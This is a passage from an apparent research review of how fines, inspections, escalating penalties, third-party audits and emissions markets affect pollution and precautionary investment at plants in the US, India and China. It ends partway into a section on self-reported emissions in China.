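*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) measured how much pollution 251 mills discharged, using data up to 2004. On average, the mills discharged 38% of the organic waste their permits allowed and 31% of the solids. In the year after a state fined one mill, organic waste from other mills in that state fell by about 6% and solids by about 8%. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already within the law.

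In the simplest theory, a mill at 40% of its limit has no reason to respond to a higher chance of being fined for violations, because it isn't violating the limit. Shimshack and Ward offer two reasons why it might.

A mill doesn't fully control what it discharges. Microorganisms in outdoor basins break down the organic waste, and how well they work depends on the temperature, the acidity and the weather. A mill that aims well below its limit will therefore sometimes exceed it by accident. About half the organic-waste violations came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half their limit.

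A fine at one mill can give another a reason to widen its safety margin. Suppose a mill may discharge 100 tonnes a month, and its actual discharge varies around its target with a standard deviation of 20 tonnes. If the variation follows a bell curve, a mill that aims for 60 tonnes breaks the limit in 2.3% of months, and one that aims for 50 does so in 0.6%. If managers think that one violation in 20 leads to a $50,000 fine, aiming for 50 instead of 60 saves them about $40 a month in expected fines. If a fine at another mill persuades them that the chance is one in two, it saves about $400. Reaching the lower target through extra treatment that costs $200 a month is therefore worthwhile only in the second case, although the mill is within its limit nearly all the time in both.

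The other reason is that the same equipment removes both organic waste and solids. A mill worried about its organic waste will therefore also discharge fewer solids, whether or not it was close to the limit on solids.

The data support this account fairly well. After a fine elsewhere in the state, mills with a higher risk of accidentally exceeding the organic-waste limit made larger cuts in both organic waste and solids. The risk of exceeding the solids limit made no detectable difference to either. But the account doesn't explain everything, because organic waste fell by around 15% even where discharges were about a sixth of the limit and an accidental violation must be very unlikely. Some of those low readings will have been good months at mills that usually discharged more.

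It is less clear how the mills cut pollution. Shimshack and Ward list production levels, equipment maintenance, the choice of products and how much attention staff pay. In the earlier paper, a fine reduced violations by 64% in the first year but by only about 27% in the second, when the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A new treatment basin would have kept working, so the mills probably responded mostly with care and upkeep, though some may just have made less paper. Care and upkeep take staff time and count as precautionary investment, but a manager can stop paying for them once the fine is no longer recent.

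### What managers say

All of this infers what managers believe from what their firms did. Surveys ask them directly, and the answers fit the theory less well.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American firms in eight industries about penalties against other companies for breaking environmental law. Most respondents didn't follow such news closely or remember it, and there was little sign that managers calculated a response to each case. Firms that could recall more cases were more likely to say they had acted to improve their environmental performance. But Thornton and colleagues point out that a firm already working on its compliance has more reason to notice other firms' fines.

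They concluded that most firms were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty reassured these firms that they weren't foolish to obey, and reminded them to check that their routines still worked. It did not usually make punishment seem more of a threat. They found some support for a vaguer kind of deterrence, a background sense that enforcement exists.

The other well-known survey gives deterrence theory less support. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes. They asked how likely the executives thought detection and punishment were and how severe the punishment would be, then compared the answers with each home's self-reported and officially recorded compliance. Executives who thought detection more likely complied better on some measures, but beliefs about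 the likelihood or severity of sanctions did not predict compliance. The theory worked no better for owners, profit-making homes or executives who said they thought about sanctions a lot. *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up with the same homes, also found no general support for the theory.

The nursing-home survey compared managers with one another, so its results can differ from those of the paper-mill studies without contradicting them. Suppose the manager of a badly run home has had trouble with inspectors and puts the chance of being caught at 50%, while the manager of a good home has never had trouble and puts it at 5%. Across the two homes, higher perceived risk goes with worse compliance, even if raising either manager's estimate would improve their home. Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones has the same problem. The mill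 studies avoid most of it by following the same mills before and after a fine. The 1994 follow-up also had data over time, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

A large effect also doesn't require most managers to react. If only one reading in 80 breaks the limit, a few careless mills could account for the whole two-thirds fall in violations, while nearly everyone else truthfully told a survey that the news changed nothing. Discharges within the legal limit fell too, at clean and dirty mills alike, which a few careless mills can't explain. A reminder to check existing routines could explain it, because a mill that checks its treatment basins after reading about a fine will discharge a bit less, however far it was from the limit.

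The surveys and the mill data both show that news of a fine has some effect, but they point to different reasons. Two findings from the mill data suggest that the news acts as a real threat and not just a reminder. Mills responded to fines but showed no detectable response to formal warnings, which would also have reminded them. They also responded more where an accidental violation was more likely. Neither finding is conclusive, because the sample had only 44 warnings and orders, and news of another mill's warning may not travel far.

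Managers seem able to weigh the probability of a fine when they are told it. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* put hypothetical choices to environmental managers at American businesses covered by the Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to a larger fine and to a likelier one, much as Becker's risk-neutral offender would. Their past experience of penalties and their workplace's attitudes to the environment also affected their responses. In practice, managers have to guess the probability, as participants in the German laboratory experiment did. A fine at a neighbouring firm is one of the few pieces of hard evidence they have, which may be why a single fine can affect their behaviour so much.

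## Escalating penalties and pollution control investment under the Clean Air Act

Paper mills that heard about a neighbour's fine seem to have responded mostly by taking more care and doing more maintenance, which a manager can stop a year later. A new scrubber costs far more and stays in place. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies when American plants make such investments under the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law. Few enforcement studies come closer to measuring precautionary investment, although this one records only whether a plant invested, not how much it spent.

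### From violator to high priority violator

The Act requires plants to keep their emissions at or below what the best available technology can achieve. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts inspect plants regularly. If an inspection or the plant's own report reveals a breach, the plant becomes a violator. It then faces more inspections, which may find further breaches, and remains a violator until it has resolved every breach.

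EPA can designate a plant as a high priority violator if its violations are especially serious or repeated. In the years the economists studied, some grounds for this were clear-cut, such as failing to obtain a required permit, while others left room for judgement, such as a violation by "a chronic or recalcitrant violator". High priority status brings more frequent inspections, higher fines and deadlines for both the plant and the regulator. To leave it, the plant has to resolve every outstanding violation, including minor ones that would not have triggered the status.

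In 2011, during work to improve a Texas oil refinery's efficiency, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery became a high priority violator, and the next year the regulator fined it twice as much for a minor release as it had for similar earlier ones. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments, including a major upgrade to its emissions monitoring.

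The economists' data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The figures below are for a single quarter.

| | In compliance | Violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
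| Chance of investing in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

A high priority violator is about four times as likely to pay a fine as an ordinary violator, and its fines are about three times as large (roughly $67,500 against $22,000). Counting violators that pay nothing, its average fine is therefore 13 times as high. Its pollution damage, the estimated cost to society of its emissions, is only about twice as high, so fines rise much faster than harm. High priority status is close to Harrington's strict list, and ordinary violator status is a milder list between it and compliance.

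About 88% of plants were in compliance throughout, and only 4% ever became high priority violators. EPA has since changed how it identifies these violators, replacing a complicated matrix of violations with six criteria, according to *Clean Air Act Revision Makes Two Major Changes to Policy* (2014), a legal alert from the law firm Dykema.

### The plant's choice

In the economists' model, the regulator acts first each quarter, deciding whether to inspect, what to fine and what status to assign. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest. It does so if

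C < β(W₀ − W₁).

C is the cost of investing now. W₀ is what the plant expects to lose from next quarter onwards if it doesn't invest, through fines, inspections, high priority status and any later investment. W₁ is the expected loss over the same period if it does invest, and β discounts future losses by 5% a year. The investment may not work; among high priority violators that invested, 49% were in compliance a quarter later, 26% were ordinary violators and 25% were still high priority violators.

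Blundell and colleagues used the enforcement records to estimate how regulators treat a plant, given its status, recent violations, recent investments, region and industry. They then searched for the costs that best explain when plants invested. For example, if plants invest when it would save them $500,000 in future fines but not when it would save $400,000, investing must cost them between $400,000 and $500,000. Because scrutiny rises more steeply in some regions and industries than in others, the economists could separate the cost of a fine from the cost of an inspection or of high priority status.

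The method expresses each of a plant's costs as an equivalent fine. If all plants have the same costs, an investment costs a plant as much as a fine of about $480,000. Being a high priority violator for a quarter costs as much as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines and inspections. Bad publicity may explain this cost, since reporters obtained and published EPA's watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems.

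The dollar cost of an investment is probably higher than $480,000. In a Census Bureau survey, plants that bought air pollution equipment spent an average of $1.1 million on it. If the two figures describe the same investments, a $1 fine is about as bad for a plant as losing $2.30. Blundell and colleagues think the equivalent loss may be close to $3, because the survey leaves out costs such as lost output. Legal bills and damage to the plant's reputation could account for the loss beyond the fine itself.

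Costs clearly differ across plants. About 30% of investments were followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, compared with about 2% if investments came at random. When the model allows costs to vary, investing costs 96% of plants the equivalent of a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. High priority status costs the largest group of plants $5,600 a quarter and the next largest $38,500.

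### Removing the escalation

The economists then simulated a regulator that fines all violators alike, whether or not they are high priority, and collects the same total in fines as before. Pollution damage rises by 164%. Without escalation, keeping damage at its original level would take 519% more in fines.

In the 2019 working paper, which puts the rise in damage at 167%, replacing escalating fines with equal ones raises the share of plants in high priority status from 1.3% to 30%, but lowers the share investing in a given quarter only from 0.54% to 0.47%. The rise in damage comes from changes in which plants invest and when. Under escalating fines, plants that can fix their problems cheaply do so while they are ordinary violators, and plants with higher costs wait until they become high priority violators. With equal fines, many of the plants with higher costs never have enough reason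 to invest.

The simulation changes more than "equal total fines" suggests. It sets the direct cost of high priority status to zero, which removes the publicity along with the steeper fines. And because total fines are fixed, the average fine per violator falls as the number of violators grows, from roughly $6,000 a quarter to about $900. Each plant that stops complying therefore lowers the average fine for the others. The 164% is the effect of abolishing the whole high priority system while holding total fines constant.

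Making the existing system harsher does much less. Doubling the fines for high priority violators cuts pollution damage by only about 3%.

### What the estimate rests on

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much plants' costs differ. If all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raises damage by only 21%, which could be due to chance. When costs vary, the working paper's margin of error runs from a rise of about 30% to one of about 290%. Osterhaus (2022), in *A Sparse Grid Approach for the Nonparametric Estimation of High-Dimensional Random Coefficient Models*, re-estimated the model from the same data. The original statistical method gave a rise of 163%, and two alternatives gave 178% and 88%. The average cost of a quarter in high priority status was about $26,000 by the original method but about $113,000 by the other two. Escalation very probably reduces pollution, but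 the 164% estimate is imprecise.

The pollution figures are weaker. EPA's emissions inventory covers only two of the years in the data, and the economists could match only 59% of their observations in those years. They therefore gave each simulated plant the average emissions of real plants with the same compliance status, region, industry and likely harm. A plant that becomes a high priority violator in the simulation takes on the emissions of real high priority violators, which may be dirtier for other reasons, such as size or age. Among utilities, the average high priority violator causes $78 million of damage a quarter, compared with $15 million for the average compliant plant. Few power stations would pollute five times as much just because they fell out of compliance, so the simulation probably overstates the extra damage from violations.

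The records don't list investments either. Blundell and colleagues inferred most of them from codes showing that a regulator had marked a violation as resolved, so the finding that investment leads back to compliance is partly a result of how they measured investment. They checked this measure against Texas records of new pollution control devices. At plants that appear in both sets of records, 45% of the inferred investments had a new device within four quarters. The others may be changes that needed no new device, or cases where one set of records lagged behind the other. "Investment" here therefore means roughly a substantial fix, which only sometimes includes new equipment.

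The model also assumes that managers know how regulators will treat them. Surveys of managers cast some doubt on this, although managers of plants already in violation have more incentive than most to learn the rules.

The model's most important limit for studying precautionary investment is that only plants already out of compliance can invest. The economists saw signs of investment at compliant plants, but violations became more likely afterwards, so they treated these investments as ordinary business projects. The model therefore can't show whether the threat of high priority status leads a compliant plant to invest in staying compliant. If it does, escalation is worth more than the simulation implies.

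### Frequent and infrequent violators

By contrast, Shimshack and Ward (2022), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, found that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at plants that seldom violate. They studied violations of the Clean Water Act, not investment in pollution control.

An extra fine prevents more violations among usually clean plants because the regulator has to issue fewer fines to carry out its threat, not because these plants are more sensitive to it. Suppose a regulator promises to fine one more violation in every ten, and this prevents five violations a year among the usually clean plants and five among the frequent violators. If the clean plants still commit 20 violations a year and the frequent violators 200, the regulator has to issue two extra fines to the clean plants and 20 to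 the frequent violators to keep its promise. Each extra fine prevents 2.5 violations among the clean plants and 0.25 among the frequent violators.

This seems to contradict the case for escalation, in which regulators are lenient with occasional violators and severe with persistent ones. Much of the conflict comes from the models' assumptions. In the Clean Air Act model, threatening clean plants has little value because they can't invest in prevention, whereas Shimshack and Ward count that prevention. A regulator could also combine the two approaches by reliably punishing rare violations at good plants and imposing heavier penalties on plants that don't fix their problems. The high priority system does only part of this, since fewer than 3% of ordinary violators pay a fine in a given quarter.

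### Studies of steel and paper plants

An older study of the American steel industry, Wayne Gray and Mary Deily's *Compliance and Enforcement* (1996), found that plants complied more with air pollution rules when they faced more enforcement, and that regulators then eased off the plants that complied. The study measured compliance, not spending.

Gray and Ronald Shadbegian studied spending in *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (1998). New paper mills in states with strict rules chose cleaner technology, but strictness had little or no effect on annual investment at existing mills. Mills that spent more on pollution control spent less on production, by nearly the same amount. These results concern the strictness of a state's rules, not the chance of an inspection, but they suggest that a tougher regulator doesn't always increase total investment.

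### When a small fine can move a large investment

An average fine of $8,050 a quarter is too small on its own to justify an investment equivalent to a $480,000 fine. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a plant would need about 29 years of avoided fines to recover the cost. But a high priority violator also bears a cost of $10,900 a quarter from its status, and it faces more inspections and new violations than a compliant plant. Using the estimates that assume all plants have the same costs, the total comes to about $22,600 a quarter more than a compliant plant pays, so an investment that was certain to work would pay for itself in a little over six years. The estimates for inspections and new violations are imprecise, but leaving them out lengthens the period only to about eight years.

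The fine can matter because it is part of a cost that recurs until the plant fixes the problem. A one-off fine of the same size, with no change in the plant's regulatory status, would give it almost no reason to invest.

The model also lets the cost of investing vary from quarter to quarter, with an estimated standard deviation of about $300,000. Plants tend to invest when the cost is unusually low, so those that invest typically pay much less than the average of $480,000. This is realistic for heavy industry. Gray and Shadbegian found that paper mills tended to invest in pollution control and production in the same years, probably because shutting down a mill for renovation is expensive. A modest penalty may be enough to get a mill to add a scrubber to work it was already planning.

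The effect of escalating penalties depends on the regulator following through. EPA (2009), a review by the agency's inspector general, found that in many cases EPA and the states were not addressing high priority violations on time, which generally meant within 270 days. Delay alone weakens deterrence only slightly, since at a 5% annual discount rate a fine paid two years late loses about a tenth of its present value. The effect is much larger if managers conclude that the fine will never come.

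## More inspections and better auditors in Gujarat

American regulators were often slow to act on violations they already knew about. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat imposed severe penalties, but often didn't know which plants deserved them. From 2009 to 2011 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran two experiments with this regulator. In one, they doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, and pollution barely changed. In the other, they gave the private auditors who report on plants better reasons to tell the truth, and pollution fell. Both experiments mainly measured pollution and compliance, so they provide only indirect evidence on spending.

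The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. It can warn a plant, order it to close, or have its water and electricity cut off. In 2008 it issued seven or eight closure orders for every 100 plants that later took part in the inspection experiment.

### Twice as many visits

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the inspection experiment, which covered 960 plants. A lottery picked 480 of them to receive about twice as many inspections as the rest, so officials did not choose where the extra visits went. In the year before the experiment, inspectors visited the average plant about 1.2 times and visited about 40% of plants less often than the rules prescribed.

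The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group an inspection report came from. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) finds no sign in their records that they treated the two groups differently. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the visits themselves.

Doubling the inspections made very little difference to pollution. Among plants with the usual number of inspections, about 60% of pollution readings in the final survey were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points and lowered average pollution by 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Either change could be due to chance. The extra inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings below higher thresholds, set at several multiples of the limit,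 so the few plants that responded were probably close to the limit already.

Shortly before the final survey, the economists also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their obligations, but it had no detectable effect on pollution or compliance. This is some evidence against the reminder effect that the surveys of American managers suggested, though the plants had little time to act on the letter.

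### Where the penalties went

Most violations in Gujarat led to nothing worse than a letter. The board's records show that it dropped the case in about 83% of the rounds in which it could have taken a further step. That share was only about 16 percentage points lower when a reading was more than five times the legal limit.

When the board did act, it responded more severely to larger violations. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the paper on the audit experiment, reports that closure warnings and disconnections made up less than 10% of the board's actions against plants with pollution readings up to 1.5 times the limit, less than 40% at two to five times, and more than 70% above ten times. About three in four violators in the paper's count were below five times the limit, so a visit to a randomly chosen plant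 was unlikely to end in a serious penalty.

One plant's file shows how a plant could respond to a serious penalty. An inspector visited in September 2008, and the following January the board ordered the plant to close. Sixteen days later the plant installed pollution control equipment. After two more inspections, the board ordered it to close again in May, apparently because the remedy was inadequate. Eight days later the plant reported a change to its production process, and in June the board let it reopen. Spending of this kind usually settled a case. When a plant documented that it had complied, typically with an invoice from the firm that installed the equipment, the board was about 25 percentage points more likely to drop the case than when the plant did nothing.

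### Should inspectors choose?

Officials normally chose which plants to visit. They sent inspectors to half the plants less than once a year, and as many as ten times to those they expected to be dirtiest. The visits officials chose found more extreme violators than the random ones did.

The experiment changed both the number of visits and how the board chose which plants to visit, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects. To separate them, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the board sees an imprecise signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will cut pollution the most. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigns cut pollution by three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

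The board managed this even though it knew little about how much each plant polluted. Suppose one plant in 20 is an extreme polluter and only extreme polluters clean up after a visit. Random visits would then find one 5% of the time. An inspector whose suspicions are right only 15% of the time would produce three times as much abatement. A regulator can therefore choose plants far better than random selection would and still miss many of the worst ones.

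The figure of three comes from a simulation that assumes officials are trying to reduce pollution. An official who can choose which plants to visit can also spare friends and harass others. This is an old problem in India. Pande and Ryan's lecture slides for the International Growth Centre (IGC 2023) quote former prime minister Manmohan Singh's warning that environmental standards must not bring back the "License Permit Raj", the system of official permissions that India began to dismantle in the 1990s. Even if Gujarat's officials did play favourites, they still found more extreme polluters than random selection did.

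A regulator can also combine the two methods. OSHA drew its lottery only from workplaces with high injury rates, so even its random visits went to dangerous places. The Gujarat lottery covered a much more mixed group of plants, which may partly explain why it achieved less.

### Auditors whom the plants paid

The board's other main source of information was a system of third-party audits. The High Court of Gujarat created it in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified firm to audit them every year. The firm visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

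But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do with the auditors of their accounts, so an honest auditor risked losing the client. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. Anyone writing an audit requirement, including the governments now doing so for AI developers, has to decide who chooses the auditor.

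To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were at 75% to 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

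Everyone involved seems to have known about the problem. The board believed the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry sued to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board didn't follow up on the audits, but lost.

### Four changes to the audit

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose about half for a reformed audit, assigned each an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

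False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still misreported some results, placing 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

Better auditors can't explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms had clients under both systems, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant with the reformed audit than at one that paid it directly.

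The economists introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Random assignment probably mattered because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unfavorable report, and an auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. Payment from a central pool prevented plants from making the fee depend on the result, but without random assignment they could still have shopped around for a lenient auditor.

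The higher fee is unlikely to have worked alone. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing results would have made more money than one who did the work. Even in the second year, the best pay was only 17,500 rupees above the worst, less than the extra cost of doing the work.

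On these averages, money alone didn't make honesty profitable within a single audit. The auditors must have been protecting something else that the rechecks put at risk, such as future work in the scheme or their certificate. Some direct evidence supports this. Late in the experiment, the colleges also rechecked plants outside the reform, whose auditors had not expected it. Auditors reported more accurately after one of their clients had been rechecked.

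The bonus seems to have helped too. Reported pollution at plants with the reformed audit rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar rise at the other plants. Every auditor in the reform became eligible at the same time, so this isn't a randomised comparison, and something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

### What honest reports did to pollution

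About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with the reformed audit than at the others. For organic waste in water, the average reading was 191 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would take the average plant to about 148, still almost five times the legal limit of 30.

This is why pollution fell while compliance hardly changed, rising from 57% by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, where the board was most likely to impose its heaviest penalties. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations and air pollution by only 0.05, but this difference may be due to chance.

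The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Much of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were real, since the plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The reform very probably reduced pollution, but perhaps by only half as much as the headline estimate.

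The volume of the plants' wastewater didn't change, so they must have cut pollution by treating it better or changing what went into it. Either would probably have cost money or staff time, though it isn't clear how much. A tentative calculation puts the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but it counts only the plants' spending on pollution control equipment, not on running it.

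The inspection experiment collected more detail on spending. Its final survey asked plants to list and give the cost of every piece of pollution control equipment and every upgrade since the experiment began, including filter bag changes. But the paper's main findings are about compliance and pollution, so neither experiment gives a clear estimate of how enforcement changed precautionary investment.

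### Why a report did more than a visit

| | Doubling inspections | Reforming audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the experiment | 960 | 473 |
| Change in pollution (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| Approximate 95% range | −0.19 to +0.15 | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Change in compliance (percentage points) | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Plants that responded | probably those near the limit | the dirtiest |

A regulator that tracked only compliance would have thought the two reforms about equally useless.

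A plant faces a penalty for polluting only if someone measures its pollution, the board learns the true figure, and the board acts on it. Extra inspections produce more measurements, but they change little for a plant slightly over the limit, because the board rarely punishes small violations. They also change little for a plant that the board already suspects and visits ten times a year. They could matter more for extreme polluters that the board doesn't suspect, but random visits find few of them.

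Inspectors often visited plants without measuring pollution, and in 2008 they took readings at only about 40% of plants. Auditors, by contrast, had to take readings in three seasons at every eligible plant, including those the board didn't suspect. Under the old system, the auditors' readings were useless to the board because it didn't receive the true figures.

Suppose an inspector visits an unsuspected extreme polluter once a year and has a 40% chance of taking a reading. If one accurate reading in four leads to a closure order, the plant can expect 0.1 closure orders a year. Doubling the visits raises this to 0.2. Keeping one visit and adding three honest audit readings a year raises it to 0.85, if the board treats those readings like its own. For a plant just over the limit, where perhaps one accurate reading in 100 leads to closure, the figures are 0.004, 0.008 and 0.034, so neither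 reform gives that plant much reason to spend.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The ranges in the table overlap, so the gap between the two experiments could be partly luck. The explanation also holds only if managers believed that the board would act on honest audits, although it had mostly ignored the dishonest ones. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants understood the board would now receive reliable reports. If so, the reform worked by making plants expect stricter enforcement, and they might have relaxed once they saw that the board was still not using the audits. The two-year experiment was too short to find out. Over a longer period, the colleges that rechecked the readings might also have started to collude with the auditors.

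If a regulator has no serious penalty, or never uses the one it has, an honest audit report should have no more effect than a random inspection had in Gujarat.

### Replacing closure with a price

The board reserved closure for the worst cases, partly because closing a plant is so drastic. Pande and Ryan's slides describe India's system as one of "large, infrequent penalties" that is costly and does little to reduce pollution. Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, joined by Anant Sudarshan, later tested an alternative, the world's first market in particulate emissions, in the city of Surat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

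In such a market the government limits total emissions, and each plant must hold permits for what it emits. Plants can buy and sell the permits, so even a small cut in emissions saves a plant money. This is true both for a plant that emits ten times the old limit and could never reach it, and for one that was already within the limit. Under the old system, neither had much reason to make such a cut.

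The experiment covered 292 plants, according to J-PAL, and a lottery again decided which of them joined the market. Greenstone and colleagues found that plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than those under the ordinary rules. Plants that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold permits to those that couldn't. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs, based on the effect of air pollution on deaths.

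Greenstone and colleagues report that plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that only 66% of plants complied under the ordinary rules. The two figures measure different things, because a plant in the market can comply by buying permits, while one under the ordinary rules has to reduce its pollution to a fixed limit. Still, the same regulator could get plants to meet an obligation almost every time, at least when a modest payment was enough.

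Gujarat has since begun a second particulate market, in Ahmedabad, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other states may struggle to copy Surat because their pollution boards are weak. A permit market spares the board from deciding whether to close a factory, but the board must still measure each plant's emissions and make plants without enough permits pay.

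## Pollution when monitoring is intermittent or enforcement is relaxed

Most regulators measure pollution only some of the time, and enforcement varies with budgets and politics. These gaps help show what kind of precautions plants take in response to enforcement. As with the paper mills, an improvement that fades when monitoring stops suggests that the plant took extra care or temporarily switched on equipment it already owned. The main studies measured pollution or violations, not spending, but the speed of a change gives some evidence of its cause.

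### One day in six

EPA decides county by county whether the air meets national limits on particulates. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and it may lose federal highway money. The monitors collect particles on filters that staff change by hand, so many ran only one day in six, on a calendar that EPA published in advance. EPA estimated that such a monitor cost about $21,000 a year in 1993, compared with $41,000 for one that ran every day.

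*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on the one day in six when the monitors ran, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. The other five days were alike. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so neither should produce this pattern.

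Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran daily or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. Where a monitor that had sampled every sixth day was permanently shut down, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former sampling days.

The gap varied a lot around the average. It exceeded 7% when the county's readings for the previous month were above the annual limit, and vanished when they were far below it. The largest gaps were in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, and in counties with many jobs in mining or wood products. Wood plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can shift work from one day to another. Coal plants often run around the clock, so shifting work would be expensive for them.

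It is less clear who was responsible. Local governments usually see last month's readings, but factories don't. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the gap. Officials may also have asked factories to pollute less on those days, though Zou has no direct evidence of this. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) later tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected dirty air, and found suspicious clusters in 14 American metropolitan areas.

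A drop in pollution that lasts one day can't come from new equipment. But Zou's comparison can't rule out that the monitors also led factories to buy equipment, because it would have cleaned the air on all six days and kept working after the monitor closed.

More frequent monitoring seems to remove most of the problem. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance.

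### A month of inspectors in China

From December 2015 to late 2017, China's central government sent inspection teams to every province in turn, for about a month each. The teams visited firms unannounced and took complaints from the public. They punished more than 29,000 companies and imposed fines of 1.4 billion yuan ($224 million), or about $7,700 per company.

*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) tracked sulphur dioxide at the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants. Levels fell by 22% to 24% (25 to 27 log points) while inspectors were in a province, then rose again after they left. In the raw city averages, the difference between inspected and uninspected places disappeared after about eight weeks, but the power plant estimates put the return to normal at 24 to 36 weeks. The researchers later estimated a fall of 25% to 52% during inspections and a reversion of 54%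 to 62% afterwards, so some of the improvement may have lasted.

About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers when the inspectors arrived. Running a scrubber takes labour and energy, and by one estimate costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Plants cut their output during inspections, but only by an estimated 3% to 7%, and they produced more than usual for nearly six months afterwards. Most of the fall in sulphur dioxide must therefore have come from plants running scrubbers they already owned.

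Pollution returned soonest at plants that belonged to the national or provincial government and so outranked the city regulator. Karplus and Wu suggest that managers of these plants were confident the city couldn't punish them, while managers of city-owned plants weren't sure whether local enforcement had become stricter and waited to find out. This fits the idea that plants respond to how strict they think enforcement is. The central government's automatic air monitors kept running, so it could have seen the pollution return, but the plants evidently didn't expect it to act.

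Other studies disagree about the campaign's effects. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the improvement in sulphur dioxide and coarse particulates persisted. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found lower particulates and carbon monoxide, but no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. Both studied overall air quality, and power plants are only one source of pollution. Karplus and Wu's result is more useful here because it comes with evidence of what the plants did.

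### When plants report on themselves

Continuous monitors record emissions every day, but the readings still have to be reported honestly. In July 2014 China cut the legal limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, and to 50 in its most polluted and populous regions. Plants were already uploading hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys.

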